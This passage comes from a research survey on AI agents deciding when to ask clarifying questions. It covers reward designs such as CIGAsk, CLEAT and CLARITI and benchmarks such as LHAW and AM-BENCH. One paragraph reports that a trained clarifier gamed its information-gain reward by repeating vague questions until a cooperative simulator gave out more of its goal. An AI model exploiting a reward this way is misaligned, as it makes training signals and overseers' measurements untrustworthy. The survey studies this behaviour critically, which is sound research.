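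These gains are less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. If half the tasks are vague, that agent is right to ask half the time and misses no vague tasks, which gives an F1 of 0.67. The two-number method barely beats this score in ALFWorld and falls well short of it on shopping tasks. GPT-5.1 almost never asked needlessly in ALFWorld but missed about half of the vague tasks, while DeepSeek-v3.2-exp caught 93 per cent of them but also asked about many clear ones.

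The extra instructions may also lower task success. Across all five test sets, average success was 28.6 per cent with a single confidence score, 27.8 when the agent could see its earlier scores, and 27.0 with two numbers. Matsnev calls this "capability dilution" and found failed runs in which the agent spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was clear. The average drop is small for single runs on 100 tasks, but some drops were severe, such as DeepSeek's fall from 54.0 to 22.9 per cent in the modified ALFWorld. The agents were also far too confident in their actions. For GPT-5.1, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points across methods and test sets, so a program that put those numbers straight into the value formula would ask too rarely.

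*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made of 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, one version is safe to carry out, and the other differs by a single change that should make the agent ask or decline, such as a missing parameter or an ambiguous instruction. The agent scores only if it gets both versions right, so always acting or always asking earns zero, and choosing at random between the two earns at most 25 per cent. Of 17 leading models from the first half of 2026 or earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 59.5 per cent, and 13 scored below 50 per cent. Skill at holding back was largely independent of skill at the tasks, so better models won't necessarily ask at the right moments unless their developers train them to.

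### Why ordinary training discourages questions

Developers usually tune a language model by showing people two replies to the same message and asking which they prefer. A second model learns to predict these preferences, and the first is trained to write replies that the second scores highly. Suppose the message asks for a hotel in Cambridge. One reply offers a hotel in the centre, and the other asks which area the user would like. The rater has to judge before anyone has answered the question, so asking looks like a delay compared with a finished answer. Raters who would want the centre themselves have no reason to notice that the model guessed the area.

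Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, add that such ratings mostly reward fluent text and don't measure how much a question would reduce uncertainty. As a result, when models ask questions at all, they tend to ask safe, generic ones. This fits the earlier finding that models rarely asked for the critical information missing from a commercial assistant's queries.

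Training a model on good examples doesn't reliably teach it when to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* reports that a model fine-tuned on about 1,300 conversations with clarifying questions gave better answers but never asked a question in the test. In other experiments, Huang and colleagues found that learning from demonstrations worked quite well, so the outcome seems to depend on the task and the examples.

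Another remedy is to judge a reply by what happens later. CollabLLM, which Wu, Galley and colleagues published in 2025, uses a simulated user to play out the conversation after each candidate reply. The reward is the average score of these possible futures:

R(reply) = E[score of the whole conversation | conversation so far, reply]

The score combines task success, conversation length and a language model's rating of the interaction. With this reward, asking about the area can score higher than making an immediate offer, because the simulated user answers and the agent then books the right hotel.

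Huang and colleagues adapted the method to Qwen3-4B. On a mix of vague and complete instructions, the share of correct decisions about whether to ask or answer rose only from 65.7 to 67.9 per cent. Because this version came from a rival team and learned from a fixed set of simulated conversations, the result may understate what the original can do. Huang and colleagues also object, more basically, to rewarding questions for later success. If the agent asks about the area and then books the right hotel, the question gets credit even if the agent would have guessed the area correctly without asking.

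Developers can also write down when a model should ask. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, told an assistant in a live conversation to ask rather than guess when a request was significantly unclear, but by default not to ask when its output went to a program. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models notes that waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long autonomous tasks. It encourages Claude to keep working where it can, for example by making choices that are easy to see and reverse, but to take special care before potentially destructive actions. Like the value-of-information rule, both documents weigh the harm of a wrong guess against the time and trouble of asking, but they leave the model to judge how large each is.

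### Rewarding what an answer reveals

Deng and colleagues reward a question for how much the answer tells the model about the user's goal. They train a separate small model, the clarifier, which reads the conversation after the agent has used a tool and decides whether to ask something. During training, the program knows the user's true goal G, a text of L tokens (words or parts of words). It measures how probable the clarifier finds that text with and without the question Q and answer A, given the conversation so far, x:

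R = (1/L) · [log P(G | x, Q, A) − log P(G | x)]

The reward is positive if the exchange made the true goal more probable and negative if it made that goal less probable. The clarifier gets zero reward if it stays silent, so asking a useless question can score worse than asking nothing.

In one example, a simulated customer wants to exchange black trainers for grey leather ones and charge any difference to a gift card. Before any question, the average log-probability of the goal is −3.26. If the agent asks whether the customer still wants the grey pair, the customer says yes and the log-probability falls to −3.32, for a reward of −0.05. If the agent asks how they want to pay, the customer gives the gift card number and the log-probability rises to −2.62, for a reward of 0.65. After that answer, each token of the true goal is on average almost twice as probable as before the question.

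The clarifier soon learned to exploit this reward by repeating vague questions such as "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", which made the usual, cooperative simulated user reveal the next part of its goal. Deng and colleagues then trained the clarifier with a stricter simulator that answers vague questions with "No, that's all", and tested it with the cooperative one.

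They tested the clarifier with five agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, although it had trained only on the shop. Average success rose from 23.6 to 27.3 per cent, with 1.2 questions per task and only 0.3 extra steps in total. An untrained clarifier more than four times as large asked questions twice as often and slightly lowered success.

For a single agent, the gains amount to a few tasks. With the clarifier, Qwen3-8B's success rate rose from 16.5 to 18.3 per cent on 115 shop tasks and from 14.3 to 17.3 per cent on 50 airline tasks, or roughly two more tasks in each. The clarifier had little room to help because missing information caused only a small share of this agent's failures. Its average success was 15.4 per cent with a vague request, 17.8 per cent with the clarifier and only 18 per cent when the simulated user told it everything at the start. DeepSeek-V3.2,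 a much stronger agent, gained 6.4 points from the same clarifier, presumably because it could do more with the answers.

Subtracting the earlier probability was essential. When Deng and colleagues rewarded only the probability of the goal after the answer, Qwen3-8B's success dropped to 12.8 per cent, below its result with no clarifier. That reward is high whenever the goal was already obvious, even if the question didn't help. Using a language model's judgement of the question's quality as the reward also failed, with 8.0 per cent success on the airline tasks.

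*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* introduces CIGAsk, which uses a similar measure but adds a separate reward for the decision to ask. The total reward has three parts:

r = answer score + 0.3 · Σ IG + bonus

The answer score measures how many words the final answer shares with the correct one. IG, for information gain, grades each question by comparing the probability of the correct answer y* with and without the user's reply u in the conversation h:

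IG = log P(y* | h) − log P(y* | h without u)

The target here is the correct final answer, which is closer to what the agent has to get right than the description of the user's goal that Deng and colleagues use. The bonus depends on whether each request is labeled ambiguous or clear. It is +0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, −0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous request or for asking about a clear one, and 0 for answering a clear one directly.

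On their own, these bonuses favour asking whenever the probability p that a request is ambiguous exceeds one third, because the average bonus is 0.6p − 0.3 for asking and −0.3p for not asking.

The main test used questions about companies' financial tables. About 16 per cent were ambiguous, such as a request for an amount that didn't specify the year. The untrained seven-billion-parameter model had an answer score of 0.312 when it answered directly and 0.177 when it always asked a fixed-template question first. When it could choose whether to ask, it scored 0.481 but asked about clear questions more often than ambiguous ones (41.0 against 32.9 per cent). The next table shows the same model after training with four versions of the reward, which combine different parts but always include the answer score.

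| Additional rewards | Answer score | Asks when ambiguous (%) | Asks when clear (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Information gain and bonus | 0.795 | 87.3 | 26.0 |
| Information gain only | 0.736 | 17.1 | 3.6 |
| Bonus only | 0.744 | 76.3 | 16.7 |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7 | 3.5 |

The bonus mostly determines how often the model asks, and information gain makes the questions more useful. Information gain can't easily train a model to start asking, because it only scores questions the model already asks. Without the bonus, about twice as many of the questions failed. In most of these failures, the model wrote both the question and the user's answer, or restated the request without asking anything.

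Clear requests are far more common than ambiguous ones, so asking about 26 per cent of them produces many unnecessary questions. If 160 of 1,000 requests were ambiguous, the model would ask about roughly 140 of those and 218 of the 840 clear ones, making about six in ten of its questions unnecessary. The problem isn't inherent to the method, since Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained the same way, asked about 81.3 per cent of ambiguous requests and only 3.1 per cent of clear ones.

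CIGAsk calculates information gain with a model that stays fixed during training. When the researchers instead used the model being trained to score its own questions, the answer score fell to 0.607 and the model asked about only 23.3 per cent of ambiguous requests. They suggest that the scoring standard shifts as the model changes. Deng and colleagues report steady progress with a clarifier that scored itself, so the problem may depend on other details of the training.

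CIGAsk is also sensitive to the simulated user. With a three-billion-parameter simulator, the rate at which it asked questions about ambiguous requests fell to 46.2 per cent. That simulator answered in line with its assigned goal in only one of the eight conversations checked, while a seven-billion-parameter simulator did so in all eight. A good question earns a poor reward if the simulator gives the wrong answer, such as 2018 when its goal specifies 2019.

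### Rewarding what an answer changes

An answer can reveal a lot about the user without helping the agent. Suppose a user booking a hotel is equally likely to want either of two areas and any of ten breakfasts, and every hotel serves all ten. The breakfast question reveals more, because it narrows ten possibilities to one, but only the area question can improve the booking. Huang and colleagues give an abstract version of this argument, and they designed CLEAT to reward the improvement itself.

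CLEAT compares two ways of continuing from the same point. In one, the agent asks about a particular missing item z, such as the travel date. In the other, it carries on as it normally would, which may include asking questions of its own. The value of the added question is the difference in expected results:

g(h, z) = Q(h, z) − V(h)

Here h is the conversation so far, Q is the expected result after asking about z, and V is the expected result of carrying on. This resembles the classical value of information, except that the classical formula assumes the agent makes the best possible use of the answer, while CLEAT measures what this particular agent does with it. In one case, a simulated traveller asked for "the same airline logo on every plane". This answer helped only the trained model, which found flights with a single airline. The untrained model copied the phrase into a search that didn't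 work.

In training, a language model first lists up to six pieces of missing information. The program picks two of them and plays out the conversation five times with the same hidden goal. Three of these runs follow a question about one of the two items, and the other two have no added question. A question's estimated value is the average result after asking it minus the average result with no added question. The estimate from a single point is very rough. If the agent succeeds half the time either way, a comparison of two runs against two has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a scale where success counts as 1.

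CLEAT therefore trains a small predictor, the controller, on many such comparisons while the agent learns from the results of each run. In use, the controller estimates the value of each possible question, and the agent asks the one with the highest estimate if that estimate is above zero. As the agent improves, it may use answers better or need them less, so Huang and colleagues keep retraining the controller. When they froze it early, scores fell by 1.3 to 6.7 points across six tests.

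They compared CLEAT with other methods, all using Qwen3-4B. The table gives some of the results for travel planning and for IN3, a set of instructions labelled as vague or complete. An IN3 decision is correct if the agent asks about a vague instruction or answers a complete one directly.

| Method | Correct IN3 decisions (%) | Travel planning score (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 65.7 | 26.7 |
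| Value-of-information threshold | 71.9 | 49.2 |
| Reward for the final result only | 66.1 | 42.3 |
| Reward for information about the goal | 66.7 | 43.8 |
| Learning from demonstrations | 77.5 | 50.5 |
| CLEAT | 84.0 | 63.7 |

CLEAT asked questions about 85.6 per cent of the vague IN3 instructions and correctly decided whether to ask on 83.95 per cent of all instructions. An untrained model more than three times its size got 70.1 per cent right. CLEAT had the highest average in all ten tests, though some leads were small. In the airline customer service test, it scored 35.0 per cent and the next best method scored 33.3, with a spread of two to three points across runs.

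To compare information with usefulness, Huang and colleagues kept the rest of CLEAT but chose which questions to try in training by how much they would reveal about the goal. The airline score fell from 35.0 to 23.3 per cent, below the 26.7 per cent they got with no guidance. They suggest that informative questions may have used up turns the agent needed for the task. On travel planning, the same change lowered the score by less than three points, so information about the goal is sometimes an adequate substitute for usefulness.

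Asking at the right time doesn't guarantee that the agent learns everything it needs. On vague IN3 instructions, CLEAT recovered 67.6 per cent of the missing details, weighted by importance. On a set of problems with information removed, it answered correctly 48.4 per cent of the time but resolved every missing point in only 34.9 per cent of cases. This may be partly because the controller can choose only from a prepared list of items, although the agent can still ask its own questions once the controller stops intervening.

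The training method also requires returning to the same point in a conversation with the same user and trying again, which isn't possible in real conversations. All the users were simulated. Huang and colleagues include a penalty for asking a question when a test specifies one and otherwise set it to zero, as they appear to do for IN3. With no penalty, the Cambridge agent would ask about the area even when it was 95 per cent sure.

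## What makes a question useful

Even a well-timed question helps only if the missing fact matters to the result (relevance) and the user can supply it (answerability). "Would you like a hotel with a blue front door?" is easy to answer but irrelevant. The answer to "How noisy will the street be on Saturday night?" may affect whether the guests can sleep, but the user probably doesn't know it.

### Which missing facts matter

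Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) measured both conditions on tasks in which an agent tries to repair a software fault described in a bug report. A repair counts as a success if it passes all the project's tests.

Researchers took 112 reports that experts had rated as badly underspecified and sorted the missing information into six kinds. GPT-5 then rewrote 500 reports to leave out randomly chosen kinds. An agent using Seed OSS 36B, an open model from ByteDance, repaired 43.8 per cent of the faults when given the full reports and 23.7 per cent when given the reduced ones.

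The researchers trained simple statistical models to predict success from the kinds of information in a report. They then estimated each kind's contribution using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A kind's Shapley value is the change in the prediction from adding it, averaged over all possible orders of adding the kinds.

In an invented example, the predicted success rate is 20 per cent with neither the error message nor the software version, 35 per cent with only the error message, 24 per cent with only the version, and 45 per cent with both. Adding the error message raises the rate by 15 points if it comes first and by 21 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 18 points. The version adds 4 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 7. The two values add up to the full gain of 25 points.

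| Kind of information | Example of a gap | Share of total weight (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error information | No error message | 34.0 |
| Implementation details | No word on which function to change | 18.4 |
| Version and environment | No operating system given | 16.3 |
| Steps to reproduce | No command that triggers the fault | 14.3 |
| Expected behaviour | No description of the correct output | 10.5 |
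| External references | A link the agent can't open | 6.5 |

Error information may come first because an error message often points to the file where the program failed, which narrows the search. The order is tentative because the confidence intervals overlap.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that the facts people omit most often aren't the most valuable ones, but their figures conflict. A table in the paper shows error information missing from 65 per cent of the vague reports and expected behaviour from 33 per cent, while the text reverses the two figures. If the table is right, error information is both the most often omitted and the most valuable, which contradicts their argument. Version details fit the argument either way, because they rank third in value but were missing from only 3 per cent of the reports.

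### Which questions users can answer

GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5 nano wrote questions about the reduced reports, and GPT-5 checked each question against the reduced and full versions of the report. A question counted as answerable if only the full report contained the answer, unanswerable if neither did, and redundant if the reduced report did. Answerable questions tended to be small, precise requests for something the user could copy or observe, such as an error message. For example, "Which Python version?" is answerable, but "What is the optimal version?" is not.

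The full report is only a rough stand-in for what a user knows. People who didn't mention their operating system can usually look it up, and a novice may not know everything an expert put in one.

In one case, a user complains about unexpected spaces in a PDF made with Sphinx, a documentation program that relies on the typesetting system LaTeX. Here are paraphrases of the questions three models asked about the same reduced report. CLARITI is a model that Vijayvargiya and colleagues trained to ask questions.

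| Model | Question | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CLARITI | Can you share screenshots of the correct and incorrect output? | Good |
| GPT-5 nano | How do you build the PDF, with which commands, do you use a Makefile, in what order do the files convert, and do you have custom scripts? | Answerable but compound |
| GPT-5 | Can you send a minimal project and the LaTeX file it generates, and are the spaces explicit or did LaTeX add them as stretchable spacing? | Unanswerable |

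CLARITI asks for evidence of the error itself, which the user has already seen. The user could answer every part of GPT-5 nano's question, but doing so involves several tasks, and someone in a hurry may do only the first. The answer to GPT-5's question might locate the fault, but a person who just wants a clean PDF is unlikely to know how LaTeX produces a space. GPT-5 could have asked only for the generated file and inspected the spaces itself. That request would still count as unanswerable in the test if the full report didn't include the file, although a real user could easily send it.

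### Training a model to ask better questions

CLARITI builds on Qwen3 8B. After learning from examples, it trained on a reward that averages four scores:

r = ¼ · (non-redundancy + diversity + answerability + relevance)

Non-redundancy is the share of questions that the reduced report doesn't already answer. Diversity is the share that aren't close copies of other questions, including questions about other reports. Answerability is the share that the full report answers, and relevance is the average weight of the kinds of information the questions ask about. A set of questions that fails one check earns nothing from the later ones. The non-redundancy check comes first because the full report nearly always answers redundant questions too, so a model could otherwise earn reward by asking for facts it already had.

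The researchers then let each model ask one round of questions on 250 reduced reports and answered them from the full reports. Afterward, the same agent attempted the repair.

| Source of questions | Questions per report | Faults repaired (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 22.4 |
| GPT-5 nano | 5.2 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5 | 5.1 | 35.6 |
| CLARITI | 3.0 | 36.8 |
| CLARITI without the relevance score | 2.2 | 32.0 |
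| CLARITI without the answerability score | 2.5 | 24.4 |
| None, but with the full report | 0 | 41.6 |

CLARITI reversed three quarters of the drop in success caused by the missing information. It succeeded on only three more of the 250 reports than GPT-5, so its main advantage is that it asked roughly two fewer questions per report. It asked about error information in 26.4 per cent of its questions, compared with 10.2 per cent for GPT-5.

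The answerability scores reported by Vijayvargiya and colleagues cast doubt on their conclusion that unanswerable questions do active harm by cluttering the agent's context. They base this conclusion on the 24.4 per cent result, but the version of CLARITI that produced it had an answerability score of 0.341, almost the same as GPT-5 nano's 0.339, and GPT-5 nano's questions raised success to 29.6 per cent. Even the full CLARITI scored only 0.373, so most of its questions brought no new information. The answerability reward clearly helped, but perhaps by changing which facts the model recovered rather than by making more of its questions answerable.

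### Removing facts from long tasks

A wrong guess can do more damage in a task with dozens or hundreds of steps, because later steps build on it. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted such tasks from three existing tests: MCP-Atlas (using outside software tools), TheAgentCompany (office work in a simulated company) and SWE-Bench Pro (repairing code).

A language model first marks the removable details in each instruction and sorts them into four kinds. The goal is what to produce, constraints are thresholds and other rules for the work, inputs are the data to use, and context is background such as jargon. The model rates each detail as 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality (whether a wrong value would make the task fail) and for guessability (whether the agent could work it out). These ratings give a priority for removal:

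priority = criticality × (1 − guessability)

The required name of an output file scores 1 × (1 − 0) = 1, because the agent cannot discover it. The name of an essential input file might score 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5, because the agent could look for it in the folder.

The program can delete a detail or make it vaguer, for example by changing "sky blue" to "a specific shade of blue". In a trial on office tasks, an agent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 29.6 per cent of the versions with deletions and 19.2 per cent of those with vague wording. Pu and colleagues suggest that vague wording leads agents to guess confidently, whereas they may notice when a detail is missing. The final test set uses deletions.

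Agents then attempt each version several times. If every attempt fails, the researchers class the missing detail as critical. The researchers discard versions that have turned into a different but complete task, such as a request for all users instead of users aged 18 to 34, which left 285 versions. *LHAW*'s four kinds of information also appear in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which tests how late in a task an answer still helps.

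The next table shows the share of tasks that agents completed successfully at least once in three attempts, averaged over four or five models. A language model with the original instructions played the user.

| Test | Full instructions (%) | Details removed (%) | Details removed, agent can ask (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| TheAgentCompany | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91 | 73 | 79 |

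Asking restored more than half of the lost success on MCP-Atlas but much less on the other two benchmarks. The average gain on SWE-Bench Pro was small largely because some models hardly asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 81 per cent of its trials there, and its success rose from 69 to 91 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11 per cent and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. All the models had been told that critical information might be missing, a warning real users rarely give.

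Further questions brought diminishing returns. When Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user as sitting there waiting to help, it asked 266 questions in 300 MCP-Atlas trials, and its average score for partial progress rose by 25.6 points. When the instructions described a busy executive, it asked fewer than half as many questions (124) but still achieved about two thirds of that gain (16.7 points).

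### How questions go wrong

Pu and colleagues used a language model to look for seven kinds of fault in the trials where an agent asked at least one question. These are the shares of those trials that had each fault, for two of the five models.

| Fault | Example | GPT-5.2 (%) | Gemini 3 Flash (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poor wording | Asks a vague or compound question | 97 | 45 |
| Wrong target | Overlooks the critical gap | 47 | 35 |
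| Over-asking | Asks for something the request already states | 38 | 8 |
| Misreading the answer | Misses what the reply implies | 30 | 8 |
| Under-asking | Acts on a guess without checking it | 21 | 31 |
| Poor use of the answer | Uses only part of the reply | 15 | 12 |
| Bad timing | Asks after it needed the answer | 4 | 0 |

Compound questions were the most common fault, but they don't seem to have done much harm. GPT-5.2 asked poorly worded questions in nearly every trial and still gained more from asking on SWE-Bench Pro than any other model. A simulated user can answer a five-part question as easily as a simple one, so this test probably understates how much trouble such questions would cause people.

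Failure was more closely tied to missing important information than to poor wording. Across all five models, the rate of under-asking was 26 per cent in all trials with questions and 48 per cent in those that failed. The rate of wrong targets was 41 per cent in all trials with questions and 58 per cent in the failed ones. For GPT-5.2, the rates of poor wording were almost the same, at 97 and 98 per cent. Some of the link between under-asking and failure follows from the definition, because one sign of under-asking is that the agent recovered less than half of the missing information.

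The 31 per cent figure for Gemini 3 Flash also understates how often the model asked too little, because the count excludes trials in which it asked nothing.

It can be unclear whether a missing instruction deserves a question. One *LHAW* task gives the agent attendance records and salary rates and asks for a payroll file with the columns "Name" and "Total Earnings". The researchers removed the instruction to calculate each employee's total earnings, and they expect the agent to ask what calculation to perform. That question would annoy many users, because the column heading already answers it.

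### Why agents rarely ask about rules

A missing goal usually stops the work, but an agent can break a rule it doesn't know about and finish without noticing. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared these situations on 48 computer tasks. Each task has a full version and six reduced versions, in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. Its constraints are mostly rules about what the agent may do, such as which files it must not open, whereas many of those in *LHAW* are thresholds and filters.

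The researchers tested five models in four harnesses (the programs that give a model its tools and manage its context), for a total of 20,160 runs. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task and obeys every rule in the full version, including rules missing from its own instructions.

Nobody answered the agents' questions. Huang and colleagues instead estimated what the answers would have been worth:

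estimated success = (1 − C) · J + C · F

C is 1 if the agent asked for information during the run and 0 if it didn't. J is the observed result, 1 for success and 0 for failure, and F is the average result of three runs by the same model and harness on the full version. Suppose an agent asks for the missing goal, gets no reply and fails. If it succeeded in two of the three runs on the full version, its estimated score is 0.67 instead of 0.

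| What is unclear | Observed success (%) | Runs with a question (%) | Gain per run with a question (points) | Gain over all runs (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.0 | 13.2 | 50 | 6.6 |
| Goal, missing | 12.5 | 31.8 | 76 | 24.1 |
| Context, ambiguous | 27.8 | 11.7 | 56 | 6.6 |
| Context, missing | 19.4 | 15.6 | 62 | 9.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 33.7 | 5.8 | 54 | 3.1 |
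| Constraints, missing | 0.0 | 4.9 | 65 | 3.2 |

The average estimated gain is 15.3 points for goals, 8.1 for context and about 3 for constraints. The average for constraints is low because the agents asked in only about one run in twenty. The gain per run with a question is about as large for constraints as for context.

These estimates are optimistic because they assume that the user supplies all the missing information, even if the agent asked about something else, and they don't count any rules the agent broke before it asked.

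The agents complied with the rules in 98.7 per cent of runs with full instructions, but in only 46.6 per cent when the rules were ambiguous and 4.7 per cent when they were missing. They completed about as many tasks with the rules missing (77.5 per cent) as with full instructions (77.0 per cent), so they had little reason to stop and ask.

Some of the reduced versions also steer agents towards a violation. In one task, the agent has to find meeting times, and the full version forbids opening a protected profile. The ambiguous version bans only clearly secret material and describes the profile as "used to confirm final submission boundaries". The version with missing constraints replaces the ban with an instruction to use any such material that seems useful. An agent that opens the profile is then following instructions, so the zero success rate partly reflects the design of the test.

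*LHAW* reported a very different result for its own constraints. On MCP-Atlas, letting agents ask questions raised success by 29 to 45 points when a constraint was missing. A wrong threshold usually makes the answer itself wrong, and the agents had instructions to ask for missing details.

The harness, which is the software around the model, also affects how often an agent asks questions. In Huang and colleagues' reduced tasks, DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3 per cent of runs with the NullClaw harness and 3.0 per cent with OpenClaw.

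### Do newer models ask better questions?

As of December 2026, most of the models behind the results on bug reports and long tasks are several generations old. They include GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Gemini 3 models, and the smaller Qwen3 8B and Seed OSS 36B. The GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek V4 models in *AM-BENCH* are more recent. The exact rates of over-asking and under-asking are probably out of date, but newer models still have trouble choosing what to ask.

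In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on computer tasks for simulated users who phrased requests in their own words. Only 24 per cent of the models' 609 questions were about a requirement the user had left out. Forcing GPT-6 Astra to ask a question did not make up for the success it lost when users rephrased the tasks. In about 60 per cent of the cases that lost points, the agent acted on something the user had mentioned but got it wrong.

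A question can also be relevant and answerable but unnecessary, because the agent could find the answer itself. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated phone and a record of its owner's past activity. If the owner says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the agent can find the restaurant in past bookings, but it has to ask for the time and the number of guests.

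Ning and colleagues measured the recall and precision of agents' questions. Recall is the share of facts available only from the user that the agent asked about. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that asked for a new fact of this kind. Claude Opus 5 had the highest recall of seven models, at 44 per cent, and precision ranged from 60 to 77 per cent. Adding a separate phase for questions raised recall and task success but lowered precision.

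*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines similar measures into a single F1 score to penalise agents that ask too many questions. This can favour the wrong agent. Suppose an agent must fill two gaps to finish a task. An agent that asks one good question and stops has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 50 per cent, for a score of 0.67. An agent that asks ten questions, two of which fill the gaps, has a precision of 20 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent, for a score of 0.33, but only the second agent can finish the task.

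## When in a task to ask

A relevant, answerable question can still come too late. Suppose an agent spends 30 actions building a report on calendar quarters before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters. Asking at the second action would have avoided most of that work. But at that point the agent would have hardly looked at the files, which may already show which quarters the company uses.

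In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Anmol Gulati and colleagues at PricewaterhouseCoopers measured how quickly the answer to a clarifying question loses value as an agent works. They took 84 tasks from *LHAW*, whose creators removed details from complete instructions, and gave agents the missing details at different points.

### How commitment limits the value of an answer

Their premise is that an answer can't help with work the agent has already done on a wrong assumption. They write this as a limit on the value of information:

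VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the gain from having the fact at the start, and VOI(t) is the gain from getting it at time t. C(t) is commitment, the share of the work that already depends on the missing fact. Suppose the quarterly report takes 20 actions, and knowing the right quarters from the start raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, so VOI(0) is 40 points. If the agent has taken five actions that depend on the wrong quarters, C is 5/20 = 0.25 and the answer can add at most 40 × 0.75 = 30 points. After twelve such actions, C is 0.6 and the limit is 16 points. Opening and reading files does not raise C, so after ten of these actions the answer could still add the full 40 points.

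(The published definition counts dependent actions as a share of the actions so far, which would make C equal to 1 after a single wrong step. The argument needs a quantity that grows during the run, so this example uses the share of the whole task.)

Gulati and colleagues expected commitment to grow at different speeds for different facts. A missing goal affects nearly everything the agent does, so commitment should rise early. A missing input, such as which table holds the customer records, affects only the steps that use the data, and the agent can sometimes find the table itself. The agent may discover a rule only after breaking it, and may then have to make awkward repairs. They based these patterns on typical workflows and did not measure C. The limit also assumes that the agent can't undo its work, which is true of a sent email but not of a draft.

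Other evidence that agents settle on a course early is modest. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta (2026) ran Llama-3.1-70B repeatedly on the same questions. The more alike its runs were at the fourth step, the less they varied overall (correlation of −0.35), but this pattern disappeared on hard questions. Runs that settled early were not reliably right or wrong.

### Supplying the missing fact at five points

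Gulati and colleagues ran each task under seven conditions. In one, the agent had the full instructions. In the other six, the instructions lacked a detail, which the agent either never got or got after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the expected run. The detail arrived as a message from the user, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask for it.

The expected length of a run is the average number of actions the same model took with full instructions. On MCP-Atlas, where agents use outside software tools, this average was between 6 and 20, so "10 per cent" means after the first or second action. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash did all the tasks, and DeepSeek V3.2 did only those from MCP-Atlas. With three attempts per condition, the experiment had 6,048 runs.

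The scores are pass@3, the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds. This overstates the success rate for a user who gets only one attempt. If each attempt independently had a 40 per cent chance of success, pass@3 would be 1 − 0.6³, or about 0.78.

In the table, a pair is one task attempted by one model.

| Test and missing fact | Pairs | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Full instructions |
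| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 18 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 28 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| MCP-Atlas, context | 5 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 65 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 50 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
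| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 21 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 24 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 31 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, context | 12 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

The value of clarification falls most sharply for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Agents that learned the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task did almost as well as agents with full instructions. By 30 per cent, three quarters of the gain was gone, and by 70 per cent all of it was. In one task, the user wanted data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet. Agents that learned early that this meant CSV, a simple table format, produced it directly. When the clarification came halfway through, two of the three models had started on a different format and had to discard three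 to five actions. When it came at 90 per cent, all three had finished the task in the wrong format.

Information about a missing input loses value more gradually on the same test, probably because an agent that doesn't know which table to use can list the tables. The score falls from 0.46 to 0.25, which is below the 0.33 for agents that never got the information, but the difference between 0.25 and 0.33 is only about two of the 28 pairs.

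The table omits constraints on MCP-Atlas, where agents scored 0.12 both with full instructions and without the constraint, so the results can't be used to judge timing. On SWE-Bench Pro, the code-repair test, scores fell from 0.81 to 0.68 as the constraint arrived later, but stayed well above the 0.56 for agents that never got it.

This contradicts the abstract's claim that any kind of clarification after the midpoint leaves agents worse off than never asking. At 90 per cent, only two of the table's nine rows score lower than never being told, one of them by a single point. Late information can still do damage. In one office task, agents learned halfway through that a budget should be in thousands, and some introduced rounding errors when they tried to rescale their finished figures. But the data don't support a general rule that agents shouldn't ask for clarification after the midpoint.

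The goal results on SWE-Bench Pro are also hard to reconcile with the idea that goals matter only at the start. Supplying the missing goal 90 per cent of the way through the task still added 25 of a possible 37 points. If the limit holds, at most 32 per cent of the work can have been committed by then, even though a goal supposedly shapes nearly every action. The agents more likely rewrote their code, which the limit assumes they can't do.

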